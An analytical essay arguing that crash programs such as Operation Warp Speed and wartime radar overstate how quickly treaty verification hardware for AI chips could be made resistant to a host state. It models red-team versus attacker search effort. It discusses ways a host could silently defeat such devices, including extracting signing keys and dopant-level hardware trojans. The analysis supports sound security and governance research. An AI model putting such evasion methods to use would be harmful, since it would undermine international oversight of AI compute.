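# Why Past Crash Programs Overstate How Fast Adversary-Resistant Verification Hardware Can Be Built

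## The argument and the hardware it concerns

Verification hardware is equipment that gives one party evidence of how another party uses its AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The equipment would matter most in agreements between rival states. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, neither would take the other's word that it had stopped. Arms control has long had this problem, and the nuclear powers dealt with it partly through devices such as cameras, seals and X-ray scanners at factory gates. Most of the equivalent devices for AI are still proposals, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

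The proposals center on chips because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data, code or a finished model, whereas a large training run takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimated that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of them.

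Governments may want verification quickly. Fist reported that many people at the leading AI companies expect systems capable of designing their own successors within 18 months. An obvious response is a crash program, which accepts much higher cost and waste in order to finish sooner. The argument here is that the speed of wartime radar, the first reconnaissance satellites and the Covid-19 vaccines does not show that enough money could deliver verification just as quickly, because none of those programs had to produce a device that would survive a capable state trying to defeat the device itself.

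### What the hardware would do

Some of the hardware would sit inside the chip. AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel already contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that keeps code and data away from the machine's operator. The industry calls this confidential computing. When a program runs there, the chip computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit) and signs the hash with a private key that should never leave the chip. An inspector, the party that relies on the evidence, can then confirm, without seeing the data, that this chip ran this program. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the other specialist in the Center for Humane Technology interview, said that a user who wants to prove a positive claim can often do so today. A treaty needs more, because the host, the party whose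 chips are being monitored, has good reason to prove the permitted work and not disclose the rest.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, was up to date. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several designs that would count a chip's arithmetic operations. The cheapest reuses counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari judges it the weakest against an adversary because firmware can access those counters and Nvidia built them for debugging.

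A signed report can be trusted only if the private key used to sign it stays secret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The forged reports would carry valid signatures, so the inspector would see nothing wrong. This is a silent failure, meaning a defeat of the device that its owner does not notice.

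Devices attached to the chip can do similar work. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, a sealed enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a separate secure processor. All traffic to and from the chip passes through the secure processor, which can encrypt or block it according to rules the parties have agreed. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret information and permanently disables the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

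A network tap copies the data passing along the cables without changing the chip. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya in which each party trusts only its own chips. An optical splitter, which has no electronics, sends a copy of everything leaving a data center to a computer that the inspector owns. That computer sends out signed hashes, and the host checks each one before it leaves. The inspector later picks past outputs to audit, and both sides rerun them in a sealed room on the site to see whether the hashes match.

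Sampling requires few checks, however large the data center. If a fraction *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the probability that *n* random checks all come up clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* equals 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic breaks the rules. The calculation assumes that the tap captures all the traffic and that the hashes are accurate. A host that had defeated the device would produce the same 300 clean checks.

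Sensors outside the computers intrude least. Power meters measure how much electricity the chips draw, which lets an inspector estimate how much computing took place. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector compares this estimate with the work the host has declared and reruns parts of that work on separate, physically secure machines. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot be used to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Classifiers that also use network and processor activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the workload.

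Engineers could retrofit taps, sensors and some enclosures to existing chips or data centers. Inspectors would back up these devices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes inspectors who count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, combines inspectors and cameras with power, heat and network measurements. Fist's modeling suggests that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 percent confidence that the world's AI chips are all where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 a year.

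### The host as attacker

The state trying to defeat these devices would have them in its own buildings. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification come from well-resourced state actors. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an article about theft of AI models, gives some idea of the organizations such a state can field. They have 1,000 people or more, including hackers, saboteurs and human intelligence agents, and can run an operation for years, tampering with hardware while they recruit insiders.

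A host that possesses the hardware has advantages that a remote hacker lacks. It can take devices apart in a laboratory and ruin dozens of them to learn how to open the next one. It can also wait for better tools, since a data-center chip stays in service for years. CNAS points out that makers of commercial security features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists protection against such attackers, potentially up to state level, among the open problems.

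The host may also be involved in making the chip. An American inspector looking at Chinese-made chips in a Chinese data center would depend on a designer, a manufacturer and an operator who all answer to the host's government. A Chinese inspector looking at Nvidia chips in Texas would have much the same worry about the designer and the operator. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) maps the possible attacks from design through manufacturing and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. Some attacks leave almost no trace. Researchers have planted malicious behavior in a chip by changing only the concentration of dopants, the impurities that set silicon's electrical properties. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, this adds no circuitry, and standard optical inspection would not find it.

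The host will also worry that the inspector's device is there to spy, and will want to examine every part of it before letting it in. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the FlexHEG design to be fully open source. That seems necessary for trust, but it gives attackers the blueprints from the start, so security has to depend on the keys and the physical protection.

How strong the device's protection must be depends on whether anyone will inspect it. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter without destroying its function or its secrets. A tamper-evident device may be possible to open, but opening it leaves a sign that an inspector will find. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, as it is for IAEA verification, and CNAS calls it a relatively feasible next step where occasional physical inspections are possible. This standard is considerably easier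 to meet, but an adversary can still try to defeat the seal or the person who checks it.

### Published time estimates

Estimates of how long all this would take range from under two years to about eight, largely because they cover different things. The comparison with crash programs depends a good deal on whether the estimates include time for a red team, a group paid to attack a system and find its flaws before a real opponent does.

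CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could harden their chips in 18 months to four years, and that the main difficulty would be tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing. Ansari, citing Aarne and colleagues, adds four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Development and spread together would take five and a half to eight years. CNAS also recommends red teams and bounties for finding flaws, but as a separate government program alongside a staged rollout, and it does not indicate that the 18 months to four years include them.

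A retrofit would avoid the wait for new chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEG "could likely be designed and tested in less than two years" and then fitted to existing hardware. Their estimate includes testing, but they don't say what kind. Unlike checking that a device works, paying experts to break it has no obvious end. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, expected the research and development to take "several years" and also gave no separate figure for hostile testing.

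*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines a whole verification system and concludes that states could verify rules on data-center computing "within a few years" if they made serious efforts. The system needs narrow-purpose hardware in data centers and a special data center that all sides have checked. In the report's comparison of agreements, such rules go from unverifiable today to verifiable after five years of serious effort. The report reaches this result under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions about decentralized training, fast algorithmic progress, secret military and intelligence uses of AI, and treaties that cover even those uses. None concerns how long a state would need to break the hardware, and the headline estimate includes no time for finding out.

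A shorter estimate comes from AI 2040, a scenario whose "Plan A" has the United States and China monitor each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the necessary technology is one to two years from ready, an estimate that does not mention hostile testing. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist.

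Fist allows at least two years for a change to the chip, even if the design is finished on day one, because designers must lock it a year before manufacture starts and the new chips take another year to make up most of the world's computing power. A majority is a low threshold for a treaty, since Friedman says Plan A aims for about 99 percent. Informal estimates from 2026 put firmware changes at one to two months, a small extra controller on the circuit board at a few months, and changes to the die, the piece of silicon itself, at more than two years. These estimates cover engineering and manufacture but include no time for testing the hardware against attack.

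Security work lengthens the schedule even in ordinary chip design. In I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*, Serge Leef, a program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that a modern chip can take six to nine months to design, and twice as long if the design is to be secure. He was talking about chips in general, not treaty equipment. Egan came closest to an estimate for adversary resistance when she said that hardening the devices until they were "adversary proof" was "well over a year away" and would take a lot of time and experimentation. Her estimate is only a lower bound, given by one expert in conversation. Nobody seems to have published a detailed schedule that specifies how many months the red team would need.

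### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against the crash-program precedents is this:

1. Past crash programs produced working technology unusually fast.
2. The main obstacle in those programs was nature or a deadline. Nature can be difficult, but it does not study a device and change its behavior in order to defeat it.
3. The main obstacle for verification hardware is a state that holds the device, studies it for years and adapts to what it learns.
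4. Therefore the speed of past crash programs is a poor guide to how fast this hardware can be ready, and probably an optimistic one.

The claim about nature and deadlines is the easiest to attack, because it is a historical generalization and several wartime programs faced intelligent enemies. The British and Germans jammed each other's radar, and leading mathematicians worked to break cipher machines. If such devices were both quick to build and hard to defeat, the argument is much weaker.

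The step from the third premise to the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that money shortens hostile testing less than it shortens engineering. A government can run three production lines at once, and it can also hire three red teams at once, but it can't readily buy the knowledge that those teams have found the last serious flaw. How much this matters depends on the standard the device must meet. A flaw may be tolerable for a while if inspectors visit often and the device only has to show signs of tampering, but it may not be if the device is left alone for a decade.

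The argument only removes one reason to expect that verification hardware can be built quickly. It doesn't show that building it must be slow. Past crash programs are a poor guide, but an estimate based on them could still turn out right by luck.

People invoke crash programs for AI fairly often, but mostly for building AI rather than verification hardware. Fortune's *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (2025) reports that a US congressional commission proposed an effort to develop advanced AI modeled on the atomic bomb program. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* uses the American Covid-19 vaccine program as a model for AI in general.

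Proposals that deal more directly with verification borrow less from past crash programs. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a dedicated, publicly backed, DARPA-style research program. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes a designated verification project as part of a single large AI effort. CNAS borrows the advance market commitment from vaccines, in which a government guarantees buyers for a product before anyone has developed it; the CNAS version would reward chip firms with export access. CNAS uses this precedent to propose a way to fund the work and makes no claim about how long the work would take. Fist and Egan draw their historical lessons from arms-control equipment, which is a much better match.

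Nobody appears to have published the full argument, though parts of it are in print. Egan's explanation of why tamper-proofing is so hard, that designers have to anticipate one of the most sophisticated actors in the world, is more or less the third premise. Nobody prominent appears to have published the exact inference the argument attacks, which predicts a date for verification hardware from how quickly radar or vaccines were developed. The argument is therefore best read as a warning about a comparison that officials are likely to make once they feel short of time.

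Whether the warning is sound depends on the cases, which can be compared using four questions. One is who held the device. An opponent who only sees a device from a distance has to guess how it works, while the host of an AI chip can examine it under a microscope.

Verification hardware also differs from the products of past crash programs in how visible its failures are. If an aircraft will not fly, its builders find out the same day and can start fixing it. An inspector who receives forged reports with valid signatures may never learn they are forged, and so has no reason to fix anything.

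It also matters whether the builders could change the device after fielding it, since a flaw they can soon fix is less serious than a permanent one. Verification hardware is only partly changeable. Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory firmware updates about every three months, but I-Connect007 describes changes to the security of a finished chip design as nearly impossible.

How long the device had to last also matters. A device that must protect a secret only until a battle ends can have a weaker design than one that must protect it for the life of a treaty, and a device installed in a data center this year will face attack tools that nobody has built yet.

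## Covid-19 vaccines: testing against nature compared with testing against an attacker

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, is probably the crash program that officials today remember best. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense announced it on May 15, 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. That December, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized two vaccines for emergency use, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this as considerably faster than any earlier vaccine development in the country.

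The vaccine program is a serious test of the argument because it included the difficult step of testing. Tens of thousands of people took part in trials before the FDA authorized any vaccine. If a crash program could test a vaccine that thoroughly in about five months, an official might reasonably ask why another couldn't test a tamper-resistant enclosure in the same time.

### How the program saved time

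Companies normally wait for the results of one vaccine trial before paying for the next, partly to limit their financial risk, because later trials are especially expensive. For Covid-19 vaccines, federal money covered much of that risk, so companies could start the next trial without waiting for those results.

The government backed six candidates built on three technologies. Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make one of the virus's proteins. Two used an altered, harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, and two contained the protein itself. If each candidate had a 30 percent chance of success, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. Candidates that share a technology may fail for the same reason, so it made sense to back more than one technology. Backing only one candidate could easily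 have gone wrong. Sanofi and GSK's candidate had still not reached final-stage trials by the end of January 2021, and CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which was not among the six, reached only 48.2 percent efficacy, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*.

Companies also overlapped their trials. A phase 1 trial tests safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy people. Phase 2 tests for signs of effectiveness and short-term side effects in dozens to hundreds, and phase 3 measures protection in a much larger group. GAO found that every Warp Speed company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, which would normally have taken it six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. But all six collected initial safety data from a small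 number of people before giving their vaccines to thousands.

Manufacturing started during the trials so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. If it had failed, the manufacturer would have thrown them away. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and picked one that seemed likely to work, knowing it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. Production still ran into delays that money could not quickly remove. At the end of January 2021, the government had received just under a third of the 200 million doses due by the end of March, and one factory was waiting four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

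Much of the science behind the vaccines predated Warp Speed. Researchers had spent years studying the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so they had good reason to target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* dates the start of Moderna's phase 1 trial to March 16, 2020, two months before the program existed. No regulator had licensed an mRNA drug or vaccine for people before the pandemic, but companies had worked on such technologies long enough to have safety data. One company in the program had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies of its vaccine technology and saw no need to repeat them for Covid-19.

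A government could use most of these methods for verification hardware. It could pay for six designs at once, order parts before the designs were final, and start from the confidential computing features that chips already have. But funding six designs only helps if someone can tell which ones work. For vaccines, phase 3 trials showed this in a few months.

### The two large trials

Both trials started in July 2020. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech first planned to enroll 30,000 people and later raised the target to 44,000. *From Bench to the Clinic* reports that their trial randomly assigned 43,548 volunteers at 152 sites to the vaccine or a placebo in equal numbers, with two doses given 21 days apart. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people and spaced its doses 28 days apart.

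*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports that 8 vaccine recipients and 162 placebo recipients fell ill with Covid-19 in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, compared with 11 and 185 in Moderna's. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents, or one minus the ratio of the illness rate in the vaccine group to the rate in the placebo group. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, for Pfizer-BioNTech and 1 − 11/185, or 94 percent, for Moderna.

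Those cases, though few among 74,000 volunteers, provide nearly all the information about efficacy in a trial of this kind. The planners decide in advance how many cases they need and analyze the results when the trial reaches that number. If the vaccine did nothing, each case would be about equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of 8 or fewer of 170 occurring in the vaccine group would be roughly 1 in 10³⁸. If the vaccine halved the risk, about a third of the cases, or 57, would still occur in that group.

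The wait for enough cases is roughly the number needed divided by the number that occur each month, and a company can shorten it by paying for more volunteers. If 0.5 percent of unvaccinated people fell ill each month, a placebo group of 15,000 would produce 75 cases a month and one of 30,000 would produce 150. Doubling the number of volunteers therefore cuts the wait by about half. The virus was also spreading fast in 2020, which shortened the wait by producing more cases each month.

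Some of the waiting could not be shortened much, but the planners knew how long it would take before they started. The second dose had to come three or four weeks after the first, and the Pfizer-BioNTech trial counted only illness that began at least a week after the second dose. The FDA authorized the vaccines after a median of two months of safety follow-up, while a full license typically requires at least six months. It noted that most adverse events appear within a month and a half.

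### Why the results applied outside the trial

A trial is useful because people vaccinated later will encounter much the same virus as the volunteers did, in much the same way. The virus can't identify the groups the researchers left out, or the routes of infection they never tested, and concentrate on those. Infections among the volunteers are therefore a fair sample of the infections the vaccine will have to prevent.

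Efficacy of 95 percent is such a good result for a vaccine because the virus reaches the people it fails to protect only by chance. If a sealed enclosure around an AI chip resists 95 of the 100 known ways of opening it, a host that knows the other five will use one of them every time, so the 95 percent average is a poor measure of the enclosure's security.

Vaccine trials do miss things. GAO notes that they initially excluded children, pregnant women and people with certain illnesses, so the results might not apply to those groups. They were also too small to measure rare side effects. After vaccination began, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million Pfizer-BioNTech doses and 2.5 per million Moderna doses. At the Pfizer-BioNTech rate, giving two doses to everyone in that trial's vaccine group would produce about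 half a case on average. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

But these failures were easy to notice. More than 70 percent of the anaphylaxis cases began within 15 minutes of the injection, and by January 2021 the FDA had issued warnings for people with relevant allergies. A forged report with a valid signature gives no such visible sign of failure. The person holding the vaccine also wanted it to work, whereas the host of a verification device may be trying to make it fail.

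### The objection from Omicron

Viruses do adapt. The Omicron variant, which the World Health Organization named in November 2021, less than a year after the first vaccines were authorized, had dozens of mutations in the spike protein that the vaccines were based on. It infected large numbers of vaccinated people, although the vaccines still gave considerable protection against severe illness. If viruses can also evolve past a defense, the difference between a virus and a hostile state may be one of degree.

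The objection is correct that the virus changes too, but its countermeasures arise differently from an attacker's. Mutations are copying errors that occur whether or not they help the virus, and a variant spreads if it happens to infect more people than its rivals do. Because each change has to survive on its own merits, evolution is bad at finding breakthroughs that require several harmful changes first.

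Engineers are much better than a virus at getting past a defense. They can spend two years on a tool that is useless until it is finished. They can read the design, choose the part that looks weakest, practice on spare devices, and keep a working method secret until they need it.

Blind selection has one large advantage, the number of attempts. A pandemic involves hundreds of millions of infections, and each produces an enormous number of copies of the virus. No laboratory could try that many variations on an attack. But people can observe when a virus escapes a vaccine. Hospitals see the patients, laboratories sequence the samples, and manufacturers can then change the vaccine. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* lists a modified Moderna vaccine, designed for an earlier variant, that was already in phase 2 trials.

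The Covid-19 virus adapted blindly, and everyone could see its changes. Between July and December 2020, it changed too little to spoil the vaccine trials. Omicron is better evidence about how long a countermeasure lasts than about how quickly a crash program can test one.

### One flaw against ten thousand

The arithmetic is different when testers search for security flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a large program with 1,000,000 flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find it. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but his day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year to look for flaws. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give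 him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

With a million flaws, one turns up somewhere every 1,000 hours on average, so in a year Paddy can expect to find one and Brian can expect to find 10,000. The chance that Brian has found any particular flaw, including Paddy's, is about 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 1 percent. Anderson's published paper gives 100,000 flaws for Brian and a 10 percent chance that Paddy's is among them, but both figures are ten times too high for the numbers he started with.

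The correction makes Brian's position worse. Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's flaw after ten years, but on the corrected figures his chance of having found it by then is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10 percent. Paddy will have found about nine more flaws in that time. Repairing everything Brian finds in the first year would also hardly help, because 990,000 flaws would remain and Paddy's average search would lengthen only from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

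Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but almost certainly misses the flaw Paddy found, because Paddy can use any flaw and Brian has to find that particular one. In the vaccine trials, by contrast, nobody had to identify in advance which infection would get through.

### Why testing brings diminishing returns

Anderson's example assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, but real flaws vary. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out what happens when some flaws are much harder to find than others. They start from a standard result for a single flaw. If random testing finds it at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours is e^(−λT). A flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing but only about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

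Large systems improve much more slowly with testing than the formula for a single flaw might suggest. An earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems by an engineer named Adams found that the failure rate fell only in proportion to 1/T, where T is the amount of testing, so ten times the testing made the system fail a tenth as often.

Testing removes the easy flaws first. After T hours of testing, a flaw that causes failures at rate λ still adds λe^(−λT) to the expected failure rate. If the flaw is easy to find, the testers have almost certainly removed it, and if it is extremely obscure, it hardly ever causes a failure. The largest contribution, about 0.37/T, comes from flaws with λ = 1/T, which testers would find after about T hours. More testing removes those and leaves slightly rarer flaws as the main problem.

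Brady and colleagues show that in a large, well-tested system the number of flaws at each level of difficulty is roughly k/λ, where k is a constant. Adding up the contributions gives

remaining failure rate ≈ ∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λT) dλ = k/T.

The constant depends on how good the system was at the start and how much of it the tests cover. A system that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more. The rule holds over a wide range of T if there are enough flaws for the statistics to work. It also applies to any one type of flaw, such as flaws that leak secrets.

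Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then stops finding much. Someone who takes over often finds important flaws quite quickly, because people test what they know and expect. They conclude that a tester's results give virtually no information about how the system will perform in someone else's hands. A red team that has found nothing for three months may have a secure device or may have run out of ideas, and it can't tell which from its own results.

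Later evidence also suggests that flaws run out slowly. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* tracked flaws in Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the two programs with the longest records, and found a much slower decline than the one reported in an earlier study of software bugs.

Brady and colleagues apply the same mathematics to living things, and their equation fits an experiment that tracked *E. coli* for 10,000 generations after a change of environment. This gives some support to the Omicron objection, since evolution and software testing both remove only the defects that present conditions expose. But the model doesn't include an opponent who reads the design and goes straight to the untested part, so it predicts what a red team will miss more reliably than how long a state will take to find it.

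### The red team against the host

Verification hardware would go through two searches in turn. A red team attacks the device for T hours, and the designers fix what it finds. The host then gets the device and attacks it for A hours. If both sides find a given flaw at rate λ, the chance that the red team misses it and the host finds it is

e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λA)).

Flaws of intermediate difficulty are the most dangerous, because the red team almost always catches easy flaws and the host will probably never find extremely obscure ones. The danger peaks at λ = ln(1 + A/T)/A, and its size there depends only on the ratio of the host's hours (A) to the red team's (T).

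| Host hours per red-team hour | Red team misses the worst flaw | Host finds it | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89% | 97% | 86% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 9% | 3.5% |

A red team of 20 people working 2,000 hours each puts in 40,000 hours in a year. A host that assigns 200 people for three years puts in 1.2 million hours, thirty times as many, and the most capable state operations can call on 1,000 or more people. The most dangerous flaw would take about 350,000 hours to find on average, which gives an 86 percent chance that the red team will miss it and the host will find it.

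Making the red team ten times larger gives it 400,000 hours and lowers the chance for that same flaw to 31 percent. But the most dangerous flaw is now a more obscure one that takes about 870,000 hours to find. Its chance is 47 percent, so spending ten times the money cuts the worst-case chance by slightly less than half.

To get the worst case down to 25 percent, the inspector's side has to match the host hour for hour, which means 600 people working for a year. Getting to 3.5 percent takes 12 million hours, or 6,000 people for a year, and the world may not have that many people who are good at attacking secure chips. Past that point, doubling the hours roughly halves the risk, so a worst case of 1 percent would require about 36 times the host's hours.

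All these percentages are for a single flaw of worst-case difficulty. A real device may have no such flaw, in which case the risk is lower, or it may have several. With ten independent flaws at 3.5 percent each, the host would have about a 30 percent chance of finding at least one that the red team had missed.

### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that both sides search at random, independently of each other and with equal skill. If either the host or the red team is twice as productive, its hours count double. Designers can make their own red team more productive by giving it unsealed samples, test equipment and notes on the parts they are least sure of. If this makes each hour ten times as productive, 20 people can do the work of 200.

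Publishing the design gives the defense only a limited advantage. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) showed that, under ideal conditions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. The formula gives the same result, because multiplying λ by the same number for both sides leaves the ratio of hours, and therefore the worst case, unchanged. An open-source FlexHEG would speed up both the inspector's red team and the host's engineers. It might also attract outside researchers, whose hours would count for the defense if they reported what they found, but Anderson doubts that volunteers would study an obscure component as closely as an enemy government might.

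The formula overstates the risk if the red team and the host think alike, because the red team is then more likely to have found whatever the host will try. It understates the risk if they have different training and equipment. This is a reason to hire several unconnected red teams instead of one large one, and Brady and colleagues also recommend testers who work in parallel.

The best way out of Brian's predicament is a device with few flaws to begin with. In 2001 Anderson considered three possible ways out. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the flaws affect security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, still far less effort than Brian's. Second, a single repair might remove a whole family of flaws, as when an improved compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) eliminates a common type of memory error. Third, the security-critical part could be made small enough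 for testers to find all its flaws. Anderson thought this unlikely for products like Windows, because software companies need to attract developers and a stripped-down system is harder to write applications for.

That reason largely doesn't apply to verification hardware. Nobody needs to write applications for a device that only signs hashes, and an optical splitter contains no electronics. Brady and colleagues expect a small system with only a few defects to improve exponentially with testing, as in the formula for a single flaw, so extra hours of testing would help far more. A formal proof, which shows mathematically that a design meets its specification, could rule out whole classes of error without any search. However, it covers only what the specification describes, and a proof about a circuit's logic would not stop someone from drilling through the casing or reading a key from the chip's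 power consumption.

These exceptions meaningfully weaken the argument. If designers can make the trusted part small enough to check completely, they come much closer to the position of the vaccine developers, who knew when their test would end. The argument applies most strongly to complicated devices, and a full AI chip with its firmware is very complicated.

### Why rounds of testing take time

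Finding a flaw is only the start of fixing it. The designers must change the device, someone must build the new version, and the red team must attack it again. The schedule is roughly

total time = design + rounds × (attack + repair + rebuild).

Suppose the design takes 12 months and the device goes through three rounds, each with six months of attack, two of repair and four of rebuilding. The program then takes 48 months. A red team ten times larger could put in the same hours in a tenth of the time, which would cut the total to about 32 months. Even a larger team could not bring it below 30 months, because design, repair and rebuilding take that long.

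The larger team could instead keep the six months and do ten times as many hours of testing. In the example of the 20-person team, this reduced the worst case from 86 to 47 percent. A government can use the extra people to finish sooner or test more thoroughly, but it can't use the same hours for both.

The rounds have to follow one another because the red team cannot attack a repair that doesn't exist yet. Some repairs also fail, and some introduce new flaws. Brady and colleagues mention models in which only 85 percent of corrections succeed. Software developers can rerun thousands of automated tests after every change and catch many of these mistakes within hours. But testing a tamper-resistant enclosure often destroys it, so the red team needs new samples each time. A serious flaw can also hide others. A team that can read the signing key through a debugging port has little reason to spend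 a month cutting into the chip, and it may not learn how well the casing works until someone closes the port.

The repair step can be slow for reasons unrelated to engineering. Anderson reports that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. On another occasion, his team gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. A crash program with a powerful director should do better, and determined management could save a good deal of time at this step.

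Anderson points out that when a government agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The same could happen under a treaty if the United States and China installed the same device in each other's data centers, because each would be both inspector and host. An American red team that found a way to defeat the device would also have found a way to deceive the Chinese inspectors, so some officials might not want the flaw fixed. Flaws found by a jointly run team would be harder to keep secret.

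Warp Speed mostly avoided repeated rounds by having spare candidates. If one vaccine had failed, trials of the other five would have continued without waiting for a redesign. A verification program could copy this by attacking six designs at once and keeping the one that held up best. This would save time if one of the six was sound from the start. If all six had serious flaws, the designers would still have to repair the best one and send it back to the red team.

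The hardware's developers would not know in advance how many rounds of finding and fixing flaws they would need. The length of each round would depend largely on where the flaw was, since new silicon takes far longer to produce than a firmware update.

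## Wartime radar: fast development against an enemy who built countermeasures

Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to locate aircraft, ships or features on the ground. Unlike vaccine developers, wartime radar developers faced an enemy who responded to their work. German engineers recovered British sets from crashed bombers, took them apart and built equipment to exploit them, and British and American engineers did the same to German radar. Radar is therefore an exception to the premise that past crash programs raced only against nature or a deadline.

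Radar's developers had expected countermeasures from the start. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt proposed a screen of radar stations to Britain's Air Ministry. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), his paper indicated how to counter the technology if an enemy used it too.

Radar development still moved very quickly. In 1940 two British physicists, Boot and Randall, built a high-power cavity magnetron, a radio valve that made radar practical at a wavelength of about 10 cm. At that wavelength, an antenna small enough for an aircraft can form a narrow beam and produce a sharp picture. In January 1942 a British team began using the magnetron to develop H2S, a radar that gave bomber crews a rough map of the ground at night or through cloud. A year later, 23 bombers were ready to use it. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology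 (MIT), which opened in late 1940, developed more than 100 radar systems. At its peak in 1945 it had 3,500 employees and spent close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### Metal foil over Hamburg

Window was the British name for strips of metallized paper that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long. The German Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns and for a time night fighters, worked at 560 MHz. That is a wavelength of about 54 cm, so the strips worked best at a length of about 27 cm. A cloud of strips produced so many echoes that an operator couldn't pick out the aircraft.

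One length of strip could blind so many radars because German planners had fixed each type on a single frequency. Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, describes how the British learned the details by stealing a Würzburg radar. On February 28, 1942, paratroops raided Bruneval on the French coast and brought back its main parts and one of the operators. The Germans then started making their radar frequencies variable.

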